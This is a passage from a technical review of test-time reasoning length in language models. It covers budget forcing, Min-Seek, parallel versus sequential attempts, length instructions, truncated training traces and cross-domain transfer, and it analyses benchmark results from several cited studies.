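When p + q is below 1, accuracy moves steadily towards a*, rising if a₀ is below a* and falling if a₀ is above it. Fixed rates can therefore explain the steady decline of the smallest R1 distillation on AIME, or a rise that levels off. A rise followed by a fall requires p or q to change with length.

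For example, suppose a model starts at 82% accuracy. After each of the first two "Wait"s, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 85.8% and then to 88.3%, and would approach 93.8% if those rates continued. But suppose that from the third "Wait" on, the model corrects only 2% of its wrong answers and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy then falls to 70.5% after nine more "Wait"s, and would eventually approach 40%. These rates are invented, but they roughly reproduce the GSM8K curve. Most of the change comes from the model running out of mistakes it can correct, since the rate at which it makes right answers wrong rises only from 2% to 3%.

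Repairs probably become rarer with length, because the first few "Wait"s fix the careless slips and leave the problems that the model can't solve. Results from Zeng and colleagues support this, since repairs levelled off at under 10% while the larger distillations kept most of their right answers. If the same p and q applied to every problem, answers that started wrong would eventually be right as often as those that started right, so the rates must differ between problems. These differences can make accuracy rise and then fall even if each problem's own rates never change, because the model may repair a few answers quickly while slowly spoiling many others.

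The two-state model also shows why extending the thinking is riskier for an accurate model. If a is the model's accuracy, q is the chance that another "Wait" corrects a wrong answer, and p is the chance that it spoils a right one, then accuracy rises only if (1 − a)q is greater than ap. At 50% accuracy, q only has to exceed p, but at 90% it must be more than nine times p, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

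Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, found evidence of such changes inside traces that had not been extended. They tested Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, both of which Alibaba trained partly with reinforcement learning, on problems that involved counting days over spans of hundreds or thousands of days. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each trace into sub-thoughts that each reached an answer, then made the model answer after each one.

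The larger model's accuracy fell from 63.3% after eight sub-thoughts to 52.9% at the end of its traces, a net loss of correct answers on about a tenth of the problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose to about 85% and stayed close to that, finishing at 83.8%.

A stopping rule that works for one model can fail for another. Zhang and colleagues tried stopping each trace after two consecutive self-checks. The larger model kept nearly all of its peak accuracy, at 62.2%, while generating half as much text. The same rule lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 68.9%, because that model often needed more checks before it reached the right answer.

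### Keeping old thoughts out of view

The spoil rate might also rise because the text in front of the model gets worse. Each "Wait" adds another attempt, so the model has to work from a growing collection of repeated and contradictory thoughts. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, propose a remedy for this called Min-Seek. Language models store data about every earlier token in a key-value cache, and consult it as they write. Min-Seek controls which earlier thoughts stay in that cache:

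1. The model writes its first thought as usual, and the cache always keeps this thought and the question.
2. Whenever the model tries to stop, the program appends "Wait" and the model writes another thought.
3. The cache keeps only the shortest of these extra thoughts, and replaces it when the model writes a shorter one.
4. Before each new thought, the program renumbers the positions of the remaining tokens so that there are no gaps. The model can therefore go on past its usual context limit.
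5. At the end, the model answers from what is left in the cache, with one more "Wait" first in the version for the larger model.

Min-Seek favors short thoughts because shorter solutions tend to be more accurate. It uses that correlation more soundly than cutting traces off does, because it selects among finished thoughts instead of interrupting them.

Metel's team tested Min-Seek and budget forcing on five benchmarks with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both trained on about 800,000 examples. With budget forcing, both models' average scores peaked at two extra thoughts, 6.9% above the baseline without extension for the smaller model and 9.0% above it for the larger. With Min-Seek, the smaller model's score stayed between 7.6% and 14.8% above its baseline at every setting from six thoughts up, and was 13.7% above when the model was allowed 100 or more. The larger model's score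 settled more than 9.5% above its baseline. Budget forcing also took 29% longer to run than Min-Seek on the smaller model and 44% longer on the larger one.

These percentages are relative gains averaged over the benchmarks, so AIME's 30 problems count as much as far larger sets. The smaller model solves about nine AIME problems without extension, so solving one more raises its five-benchmark average by about 2.2%. The team ran each setting only once, so the exact gains are uncertain. Min-Seek's stability over many settings is more convincing, and suggests that old thoughts in the context cause part of the decline. But Min-Seek differs from budget forcing in what the model can attend to, how positions are numbered, and favoring short thoughts, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

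### Does natural thinking hurt on easy questions?

If long thinking were harmful in itself, reasoning models should do worse on questions that need no thinking. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 1,460 simple questions, such as how many centimetres are in a one-metre rod, and on a separate set of hard reasoning problems. Some of the models can run with thinking on or off, which allows a direct comparison. None of the models below is a small-data model.

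| Model | Simple, off | Simple, on | Thinking tokens on simple questions | Hard, off | Hard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 1,519 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 1,588 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 1,632 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 706 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

Thinking slightly raised accuracy on the simple questions for all four models. The Qwen3 models used more than a thousand tokens per question on thinking, even though they would have answered most of the questions correctly without it.

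The benchmark's main score for simple questions depends on thinking length as well as accuracy. It is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t thinking tokens, averaged over values of t from 0 to 1,000. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B's score drops from 95.8 to 16.3 because the model wastes tokens, even though its accuracy rises.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe individual questions on which a model finds the right answer, keeps thinking and then abandons it. They found these examples by generating 128 responses per model and looking for reliable differences. Such failures are too rare to lower the averages in the table. All of these models also stopped on their own, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if they were forced to continue.

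### One long trace or several shorter ones?

You can use extra tokens for more attempts instead of a longer trace. Ghosal's team compared the two on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. With a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens, extending one trace with repeated "Wait"s lowered accuracy by 11.8 points from its natural level, while a majority vote over independent traces raised it by 10.1 points, to about 92.3%.

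At 385 tokens per trace, a budget of 16,000 tokens allows about 40 attempts, so this comparison is between a vote over 40 answers and a single trace extended to 40 times its natural length. The 22-point gap therefore partly reflects how badly extreme extension works. At its best, extension reached 87.3% with about 1,100 tokens, which would be enough for fewer than three independent traces. On harder problems, the same budget allows far fewer attempts. Aghajohari's team measured an average of about 17,000 tokens for this model on AIME 2024, so 16,000 tokens might not be enough for even one attempt.

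Zeng and colleagues compared independent attempts with repeated revisions on AIME, using QwQ and the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts were much more likely to include at least one right answer. But a user still has to pick one answer, and a majority vote only helps with at least three attempts. Revision raised the distillation's accuracy only up to about 10,000 tokens. It is therefore useful when there are too few tokens for three full attempts.

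The same experiments include LIMO, a model fine-tuned on a small dataset. It scored 56.7% on the 90 AIME problems without the benefit of voting, and 68.9% with a vote over 16 solutions. This 12-point gain is nearly twice the 6.7 points that s1-32B gained from "Wait" on AIME 2024, but voting over 16 solutions takes 16 times the tokens of a single attempt.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and three chat models (two Qwen3 models and Kimi-K2). None of the five was fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning traces. Each model generated three, six or nine chains of up to 4,096 tokens, either as independent attempts or as successive revisions of one attempt. Revision was more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, with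 one tie and one loss. With six chains on AIME 2025, the larger Qwen3 model scored 76.7% with revision and 30.0% with independent attempts.

| Study | Where an independent attempt ends | Answer from the long trace | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Thinking More always Help?* | Natural length | The one after the last "Wait" | Parallel |
| Zeng and colleagues | Natural length | The last revision | Sequential for small budgets, parallel for larger ones |
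| Sharma and Chopra | Natural length or 4,096 tokens | A vote over all revisions | Sequential |

The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains much of the disagreement. If an independent attempt reaches this limit without a valid answer, the vote ignores it. In the sequential condition, the next step starts with the unfinished work and can complete it, much as Delethink did with unfinished traces. A model that needs 10,000 tokens for a problem could solve it in three sequential steps but might never solve it in independent attempts.

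The scores fit this explanation. The larger Qwen3 model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 with three independent attempts and 40.0% with six or nine. Kimi-K2 gained up to 20 points from revision on AIME, but only one to three on GPQA Diamond, where solutions are probably shorter. The paper's efficiency figures are evidence against the explanation, because they imply that the average run used only about a fifth of its nominal budget. The limit may therefore have affected mainly the hardest problems. Giving every independent attempt a large enough budget to finish would show whether the explanation is right.

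Accuracy also depends on how each study chooses the final answer. Budget forcing uses the model's last answer, so one bad revision at the end can undo several good ones. Sharma and Chopra instead combined the answers from every step, giving more weight to steps where the model was more confident. In the house-flipping example, a vote over the successive answers might have kept the correct $70,000.

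Their prompts differed too. They asked the model to review its reasoning and look for gaps or errors, whereas budget forcing adds a single word inside the trace. Explicit instructions like these did not help the R1 distillations in Ringel's experiments, but chat models with less training in checking their own work may benefit more.

The budgets are also matched only approximately, because Sharma and Chopra matched the maximum number of tokens, not the number that the models generated. Token counts also leave out some of the computation and time that revision requires. The model has to process a longer text to generate each new token, which takes more computation, and the steps must run one after another, while independent attempts can run at the same time.

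The two approaches can also work together. Muennighoff and colleagues used the model trained on their older data to generate 16 traces for each AIME 2024 problem. They either combined the answers by majority vote or used REBASE, which guides the search with a separate model that scores partial solutions. REBASE scaled better than both voting and a single longer trace, though the token counts don't include the scoring model's computation. When the team asked for up to 512 steps in one trace, 12 of the 30 responses overflowed the context window and accuracy fell sharply. The parallel methods therefore did better in that experiment partly because they kept each trace short enough to finish.

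## Setting length through instructions and training traces

Budget forcing overrides the point at which a model would otherwise stop thinking. Developers can instead state the desired length in the prompt or fine-tune the model on traces of that length, but neither guarantees that the model will think for that long. Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with three kinds of instruction, using models fine-tuned on their 1,000 examples, and none of the three kinds of instruction worked well.

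### Token limits in the prompt

Every training prompt for the s1 variant with length instructions included a token limit. The team set each limit by rounding the length of the trace up to the next power of two, so a trace of 1,500 tokens had a limit of 2,048. The team also used this variant in its truncation runs.

Without enforcement, the limits hardly affected how long the model thought on AIME 2024. It averaged 7,939 thinking tokens with a limit of 1,024 and 7,500 with a limit of 16,384. The three limits in between produced averages from 7,108 to 8,263, with no consistent trend.

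Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that current models can't count tokens, and cite earlier work suggesting that OpenAI's o1-mini can't follow token limits either. The training data may be another reason the model had trouble following limits. Each question came with only one limit, the one its trace fit, so the model never saw the same question solved at two lengths. It could largely predict the length of a trace from the difficulty of the question, so the stated limit added little information. It had also rarely or never seen a contest problem with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

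This method scored 40% on the team's Control measure, because the average length was below the limit in two of the five runs. s1-32B would have scored the same without the instruction, since its natural length of about 7,000 tokens is already below the two highest limits. An average below the limit can also hide traces that exceed it. When the team enforced the 8,192-token limit with budget forcing, the average fell from 7,108 to 5,664 tokens, so some traces must have been far over the limit.

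The method's Scaling value of −24 is not evidence that longer thinking made the model less accurate. The average lengths barely differed, and the Scaling formula is very sensitive to runs of nearly equal length. Two of the runs were 50 tokens and one solved problem apart, which gives a slope of −67 points per thousand tokens. Applying the formula to the published figures gives an average slope of about −5 with that pair and +2 without it.

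### Counting steps instead of tokens

The team next tried a coarser unit. They split each trace into steps at its blank lines, put a step limit in the prompt, and labelled every step with the number remaining, such as "64 steps left" and then "63 steps left". They counted down so that the last step would always have the same number, which gives the model a consistent cue to finish. With an upward count, the model would have to track the limit to stop at the right step.

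In the table below, the "free" columns show what the model did by itself. In the "enforced" columns, the program inserted the end-of-thinking delimiter when the count reached zero.

| Step limit | Steps, free | Thinking tokens, free | AIME 2024, free | Steps, enforced | Thinking tokens, enforced | AIME 2024, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 123 | 7,252 | 33.3 | 16 | 1,517 | 23.3 |
| 32 | 90 | 6,277 | 23.3 | 32 | 2,963 | 23.3 |
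| 64 | 80 | 5,396 | 33.3 | 59 | 4,636 | 33.3 |
| 128 | 82 | 5,552 | 36.7 | 78 | 5,409 | 36.7 |
| 256 | 136 | 7,551 | 33.3 | 136 | 7,551 | 33.3 |

With a limit of 16 steps, the model used 123 on average. Sometimes it simply kept counting below zero and wrote "-1 steps left".

When the program enforced a limit of 16 steps, each step averaged 96 tokens, compared with 56 under a limit of 256. Muennighoff and colleagues take this to mean that the model makes up for having fewer steps by writing longer ones. However, the prompt was the same whether or not the program enforced the limit, so the first 16 steps should have been nearly the same in both runs. Without enforcement, step length over the whole trace hardly depended on the limit, averaging 60 tokens for the lowest limit (16) and 56 for the highest. A simpler explanation for the 96-token average is that early steps tend to be longer than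 later ones, and enforcement cut off the later ones.

After the cut at 16 steps, the model probably continued some of its reasoning after the delimiter, because its answers averaged 1,111 tokens, up from 665 when it ran freely.

Step limits scored 60% for Control, which is also generous. The team converted step limits to token limits at 100 tokens per step, so 64 steps became 6,400 tokens. The model met that limit with 5,396 tokens, even though it used 80 steps. The token counts also leave out the step labels, which add about six tokens per step, or roughly 800 tokens for a trace of 136 steps.

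Both instruction-trained models were less accurate than s1-32B, which solved 15 problems (50.0%) at its natural length. The best results were 12 problems (40.0%) with token limits and 11 (36.7%) with step limits. Each setting was run only once, so the gap could be partly chance, but there is no sign that the instructions helped.

### Asking for short or long thinking

The third kind of instruction was an ordinary request for the model either to think briefly without excessive double-checking, or to think at length and spend any spare time checking until it was absolutely sure.

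| Request | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens | GPQA Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short thinking | 30.0 | 8,033 | 90.4 | 2,537 | 56.6 | 4,177 |
| Long thinking | 36.7 | 9,651 | 91.4 | 3,875 | 51.0 | 4,827 |
| None | 50.0 | 6,109 | 93.0 | 3,298 | 57.6 | 3,510 |

The model always thought longer when asked for long thinking than when asked for short thinking. But on AIME and GPQA Diamond, even the request for short thinking made the traces longer than with no request. The model was most accurate on all three benchmarks without a request about length.

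s1K contains no requests of this kind, so adding one makes the prompt less like those the model learned from, which may explain the lower scores. The AIME averages are also sensitive to a few runaway traces. A trace that loops for 30,000 tokens adds about 800 to an average over 30 problems, so two or three of them could account for the whole difference between 6,109 and 8,033.

These requests had a Scaling value of 25, the highest of any method compared and well above budget forcing's 15. That value comes from the slope between two runs that differ by two solved problems, and both runs scored far below the model with no request. The slope measures only whether accuracy rises between the chosen settings, so a method can score well on it while making the model worse.

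### Stated budgets in newer models

Newer and more heavily trained models follow length instructions somewhat better, at least on easy problems. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two Qwen3 models to keep their thinking under a target length on GSM8K and averaged the results over five seeds. Alibaba distilled both models from larger ones, so neither was trained on only a small set of reasoning traces.

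| Requested tokens | Qwen3-8B, tokens used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0 | 397 | 97.3 |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0 | 479 | 94.0 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3 | 565 | 96.7 |

Both models exceeded the tightest target and stayed well below the loosest. Qwen3-8B exceeded a 256-token target on 82.5% of the problems. Accuracy differed little between targets. Verma concludes that a stated budget is only advisory and recommends enforcing a limit during decoding.

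The request still had some effect, since Qwen3-8B wrote 70% more when the target rose fourfold. Verma's comparison had no run without a target, so we can't tell how much the requests shortened the thinking overall. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, the same model used about 1,600 thinking tokens even on very simple questions, so all three targets may have shortened its traces considerably.

On AIME, a stated budget had less influence. *Budget Internalization* inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning trace that gave Qwen3.5-4B a budget of either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, while allowing it up to 64,000. Responses averaged 27,300 tokens without the sentence and 23,400 with it, regardless of which budget it stated. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. Moving the sentence to the system prompt or the user's message had little effect.

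Making a model more responsive to a stated budget doesn't ensure that it will use the budget well. The same team also used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model with the 4,000-token sentence in its prompts. The sentence did shorten that version's average response, from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%.

### Training on several lengths for the same question

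If the s1 variant ignored its token limits because every question came with only one, training on several lengths per question should help. Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlCoT*, built a dataset of this kind for the Qwen2.5 chat models:

1. A model writes solutions to each training problem at four levels of detail, from detailed to ultra-concise.
2. A second model, trained on shortened solutions, writes further versions at various degrees of compression. The team first taught a pruning program to keep numbers and operators when it shortened text, and used its output to train this model.
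3. The team discards every solution with a wrong answer and counts the tokens in the rest.
4. Each solution becomes a training example whose prompt asks for approximately that number of tokens.

The final step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Since the same question appears with traces of many lengths, the model can't predict the length from the question and has to use the number in the prompt.

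On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally scored 71.2% with an average of 575 tokens. After this training, it scored 68.8% with 429 tokens at the mildest compression setting and 58.0% with 226 at the strongest. Prompting the original model for the strongest compression shortened its solutions by only 11%. Training therefore made the model much more responsive to requests for brevity, but strong compression lowered accuracy by 13 points.

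Writing a shorter solution also worked much better than cutting off a longer one. At the mildest setting, the trained model scored 68.8%, while the original model scored 46.0% under a hard cap that left it an average of 438 tokens. Fan and colleagues describe capping the length but not forcing the model to answer, so missing answers may account for part of this gap.

The main results compare levels of compression rather than requested and actual token counts, and Fan's team concedes that the length can still deviate from the request, especially with weaker models. The solutions were only a few hundred tokens long, and nobody has shown that the same training would let a model fine-tuned on a small dataset, such as s1-32B, choose between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens on a contest problem.

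*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses longer traces and adds reminders. The prompt states a budget, and each time the model uses up another eighth of it, the program inserts a special token that marks the fraction remaining, so the model doesn't have to count. Because the tokens mark fractions, the same few work for any budget. In tests, this did better than reminders every 50 or 250 tokens and better than no reminders.

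The team started from R1 distillations with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples. They fine-tuned these on another 41,000, including all of s1K and about 800 examples from LIMO, and then used reinforcement learning. For a response y and a budget of B tokens, the reward was

$$R = 0.7\,\mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) + 0.15\,\mathbb{I}(\text{well formatted}) + 0.15\,\max\!\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{B-|y|}{B}\right)^{2},\,0\right),$$

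where |y| is the length of the response, and γ is 1 if the response fits the budget and 16 if it doesn't. A response that is a quarter shorter than the budget keeps about 94% of the length reward, while one that is a quarter longer loses all of it.

Reinforcement learning began with a budget of 6,000 tokens, which was lowered in stages to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. When given a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model ended 47.0% of its responses within the limit on its own after the first stage, and 86.8% after the last. The supervised examples and the 6,000-token stage were therefore not enough to make the model keep reliably to a tight budget. This may be partly because each supervised trace came with a single budget based on its own length, as in the s1 experiment.

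Training a model with progressively smaller budgets might teach it to write less regardless of the budget in the prompt. Wen and colleagues compared BudgetThinker with ThinkPrune, a model trained by reinforcement learning to be brief but without the special tokens. ThinkPrune often finished far below the budget, while BudgetThinker used more of it, which suggests that BudgetThinker adjusts to the stated budget.

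In these tests, the program also cut off any response that reached the budget and forced an answer, for both BudgetThinker and the models it was compared with. The comparison therefore measures how much the model's own adherence to the budget adds to truncation. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier contest than AIME, BudgetThinker scored 4.2% higher on average than the original models. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing. It scored 16.3% with a budget of 2,000 tokens, against 14.8% for the original model, and both scored 28.9% with 10,000.

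### Training examples that lose their endings

Training also affects how long a model thinks when nobody gives it a limit. For a question x, the supervised-distillation loss splits into separate terms for the trace r (n tokens long), the end-of-thinking delimiter d and the answer a:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(d \mid x, r) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, r, d).$$

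The sum trains the model to continue its reasoning, the middle term trains it to stop at the end of the trace, and the final term trains it to answer. Training software usually discards tokens past a maximum sequence length. If that cutoff falls inside the trace, the last two terms disappear, and the example no longer trains the model to stop. The remaining terms make stopping slightly less likely, because raising the probability of each actual next token lowers the probability of every alternative, including the delimiter.

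Muennighoff and colleagues compared two models trained on s1K with different maximum lengths. The shorter maximum cut off 74% of the examples.

| Maximum training length | AIME 2024 | Thinking tokens | MATH500 | Thinking tokens | GPQA Diamond | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 30.0 | 20,721 | 90.0 | 5,324 | 52.5 | 6,841 |
| 32,768 | 50.0 | 6,984 | 91.0 | 3,268 | 53.0 | 3,568 |

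Training on shorter examples made the model think roughly three times as long on AIME and nearly twice as long on GPQA Diamond. The team thinks this happened because most of the shortened examples had lost their answers, which taught the model to give answers a lower probability at every point in the trace. The roughly 260 examples that kept their endings were enough to teach the model to stop on many questions, but not reliably on hard ones.

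The model trained on shortened examples solved six fewer of the 30 AIME problems, but only five fewer of the 500 in MATH500 and one fewer of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. It had apparently learned to reason almost as well as the other model. Its AIME traces averaged 20,721 tokens, and many probably reached the context limit of about 32,000 before finishing. If the finished traces averaged 7,000 tokens, roughly half of the 30 would have had to reach the limit. Forcing an answer might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the team published no such test.

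These results suggest that a small-data model's natural thinking length depends on more than how much thinking a problem needs. A setting that people often choose to save memory tripled that length, even though the questions and the teacher stayed the same.

### Cut traces with an answer attached

*Budget Internalization* includes a supervised experiment in which cutting traces had nearly the opposite effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on some of its own correct solutions, using two training sets with traces of at most about 4,000 tokens. One set contained solutions that the model had finished within that length. The other contained longer traces that the researchers had cut at 4,096 tokens before forcing an answer, keeping only those with the right answer. Both fine-tuning runs used the same settings and number of steps.

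The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, at increasing inference token limits.

| Model | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Naturally short traces | 0.3 | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
| Cut traces with forced answers | 7.1 | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

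Training on the naturally short traces left the curve almost unchanged. The 4.2-point gain at 64,000 tokens is well within the confidence intervals, which are about eight points either way. After training on cut traces, the model did better than the original with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but worse from 16,000 on. At 64,000, it scored only about half as high as the original. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 still improved its score, but by only 2.7 points, compared with 13.4 for the original.

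The three terms of the loss explain why cutting traces had such different effects in the two studies. In the s1 experiment, the cut removed the delimiter and the answer, so most examples trained the model only to keep thinking. In *Budget Internalization*, the researchers put a delimiter and a correct answer directly after the cut, which trained the model to answer in the middle of an unfinished argument. Because they selected for correct answers, answering early always worked in training, but it often fails on AIME.

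In naturally short traces, the end-of-thinking delimiter comes after a conclusion, so a model trained on them learns to stop when it has finished. On a hard problem, it won't reach a conclusion within 4,000 tokens, and it hasn't been trained to stop before it does. The length of the training traces therefore seems to matter less than what comes just before the delimiter.

The two training sets also differed in problem difficulty. Half of Qwen3.5-4B's responses on the main training set were longer than 19,000 tokens, so solutions that ended within 4,000 must have come mostly from easy problems. The cut traces came from problems that took the model longer. Part of the damage could come from learning to answer early on harder problems. Cutting some traces and leaving others whole for the same set of problems would separate the effect of cutting from the effect of difficulty.

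Qwen3.5-4B could already reason at length before this fine-tuning, whereas the s1 team's model learned to do so from its 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning with a fixed token limit also reduced how much Qwen3.5-4B gained from larger limits, so supervised training is not the only cause of this kind of damage.

### Long and short solutions to the same problems

Complete traces also differ in length, and longer ones aren't necessarily better to learn from. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* by training on three solutions of different lengths to each problem. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the 32B model from which s1-32B was fine-tuned.

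The solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, which the team prompted for low, medium and high effort. QwQ followed these prompts only loosely, so the team sorted each problem's three solutions by length instead. They kept a problem only if all three answers were right and the lengths differed by more than 300 tokens. For the Qwen model, this left about 1,300 problems, with solutions averaging 1,588, 2,536 and 3,768 tokens. Each length had its own system prompt during training, which let the team later prompt the fine-tuned model for low, medium or high effort.

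These effort prompts changed how much the model wrote, unlike the s1 team's token limits. The dataset had about as few problems as s1's, but each problem appeared at three lengths, so only the prompt indicated which length to produce. The prompts also specified one of three effort levels instead of an exact number of tokens.

Both models did worse on GSM8K and MATH500 with high effort than with low or medium effort, although they used many more tokens. Low effort was best on GSM8K, while harder problems benefited from medium or high effort. These results are averages of five runs per setting. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already scored 95.9% on GSM8K before this training, so longer thinking could correct few answers there and could turn many right answers into wrong ones.

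To find out why the long solutions were harmful, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o count the rounds of reasoning in each training solution for 100 problems and mark the rounds that contained mistakes. A round is any attempt or check that reaches a final answer. Longer solutions had more rounds and also more faulty ones. The team argues that a few mistakes followed by corrections teach a model to recover, but that too many teach it to make mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of errors, since the longest of three solutions will often be the one that went wrong, so a long trace made up only of sound checks might do no harm.

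The team used this result to build a larger training set. Their fine-tuned Qwen model solved 50,000 more problems at all three levels of effort, and they kept the shortest correct solution to each. They added some of the original low-effort solutions and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct again on the resulting set of about 26,000 examples. For comparison, they trained another copy on a randomly chosen correct solution to each problem. They didn't use reinforcement learning for either copy.

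| Training solutions | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct | 95.8 | 412 | 91.5 | 1,883 | 43.3 | 7,260 |
| Random correct | 95.0 | 938 | 90.2 | 2,670 | 39.3 | 7,691 |

The model trained on the shortest solutions used 56% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 29% fewer on MATH500, but only 6% fewer on AIME. It had learned to shorten its solutions where the problem allowed, much as Qwen3.5-4B still thought at length on hard problems after training on naturally short traces. It was also slightly more accurate on all three benchmarks. The four-point difference on AIME is about one problem out of 30, which is within the noise even with five runs, so the evidence for the reduction in tokens is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

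Muennighoff's team favoured long traces when selecting s1K because they compared traces for different questions and took length as a sign that a question was difficult. Yang's team chose the shortest solutions to the same question, where extra length more often means a detour. A dataset could follow both principles by pairing hard questions with the shortest correct solutions available.

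## Budget control on tasks other than competition mathematics

Nearly all the evidence on budget forcing comes from mathematics and science, which also make up most of the traces in s1K. On other tasks, a model may need a fact that it can't work out by thinking longer, or may have no reliable way to check its work.

### Mathematics in other languages

Translated math problems are a mild test of whether budget control carries over to other tasks, because the mathematics stays the same. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1.1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which had learned to think at length from 1,000 English traces, on 250 grade-school problems in English and ten other languages. When the researchers raised the thinking limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 9.4 points on average outside English, while the smallest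 model gained only 1.8.

These gains probably come from letting the model finish. At the highest limit, the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs averaged about 1,900 tokens, so a limit of 500 must have interrupted many of them. Extending the reasoning with one "Wait" lengthened the outputs to about 2,350 tokens but barely changed average accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 81.0%. The model solved four more problems in Swahili and four fewer in Telugu.

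The fine-tuning itself transferred well. The original Qwen model averaged 70.9%, or 74.1% with worked examples in its prompt. Training on English traces alone raised its Swahili score from 40.4% to 55.6%. The fine-tuned model mostly thinks in English while quoting phrases from the question. It did much better on the Swahili problems when made to think in English (59.6% correct) than when made to think in Swahili (44.4%).

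Training on little data may be an advantage here. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples in English and Chinese, solved only 22.4% of the problems in Swahili and in Telugu. The researchers suggest that the heavier training made the model forget these languages, although the two models also differ in other ways.

Smaller models have benefited less. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested budget forcing on a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters, made by further fine-tuning an R1 distillation. Across budget forcing and two other scaling methods, gains reached 20 points on AIME in English but averaged 1.94 points in other languages. The crosslingual researchers attribute this to the model's size, and the results from their own smallest model support that explanation. Size probably doesn't explain everything,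 because *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) also found large differences between languages with R1 distillations of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Medicine, with and without medical traces

The benefit of a higher thinking limit depends more on the subject of the questions than on their language. In the crosslingual study, s1.1-32B also answered multiple-choice exam questions from many fields, with the limit again raised from 500 to 8,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points in science, technology and mathematics but by only 3.2 in business. In medicine, it went from 73.0% to 73.8% at 4,000 tokens, then fell to 71.0% at 8,000. A higher limit affects only the traces that reach the lower one, so on some medical questions the model must have answered correctly when stopped at 4,000 tokens but wrongly when allowed to continue. More thinking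 also lowered accuracy substantially on an English test about food customs around the world.

Medical training traces might have prevented this. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, applied the s1 recipe to medicine:

1. They collected about 196,000 medical questions and applied the s1 team's difficulty filter.
2. DeepSeek-R1 solved the rest, and the team kept only solutions with the right answer, which left about 23,000.
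3. The team drew 1,000 of these from a range of medical fields and source datasets.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of the two sets, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the smaller one.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average score across ten sets of medical questions was 53.4% when prompted to think step by step, 57.8% after training on 1,000 examples and 60.3% after training on 23,000. The larger model's average rose from 61.0% to 68.2% with 1,000 examples, so training on a small dataset can improve accuracy on medical questions.

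Accuracy rose with the thinking budget up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell. That limit may reflect the training data as much as the subject matter. Most of the medical traces were around 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000, whereas many s1K traces had between 5,000 and 10,000. A model trained on the shorter medical traces would rarely need more than 4,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues also describe intervening when a model finished early so that it would use its whole budget. If they did so here, the accuracy curve combines results from thinking that was cut short and thinking that was extended.

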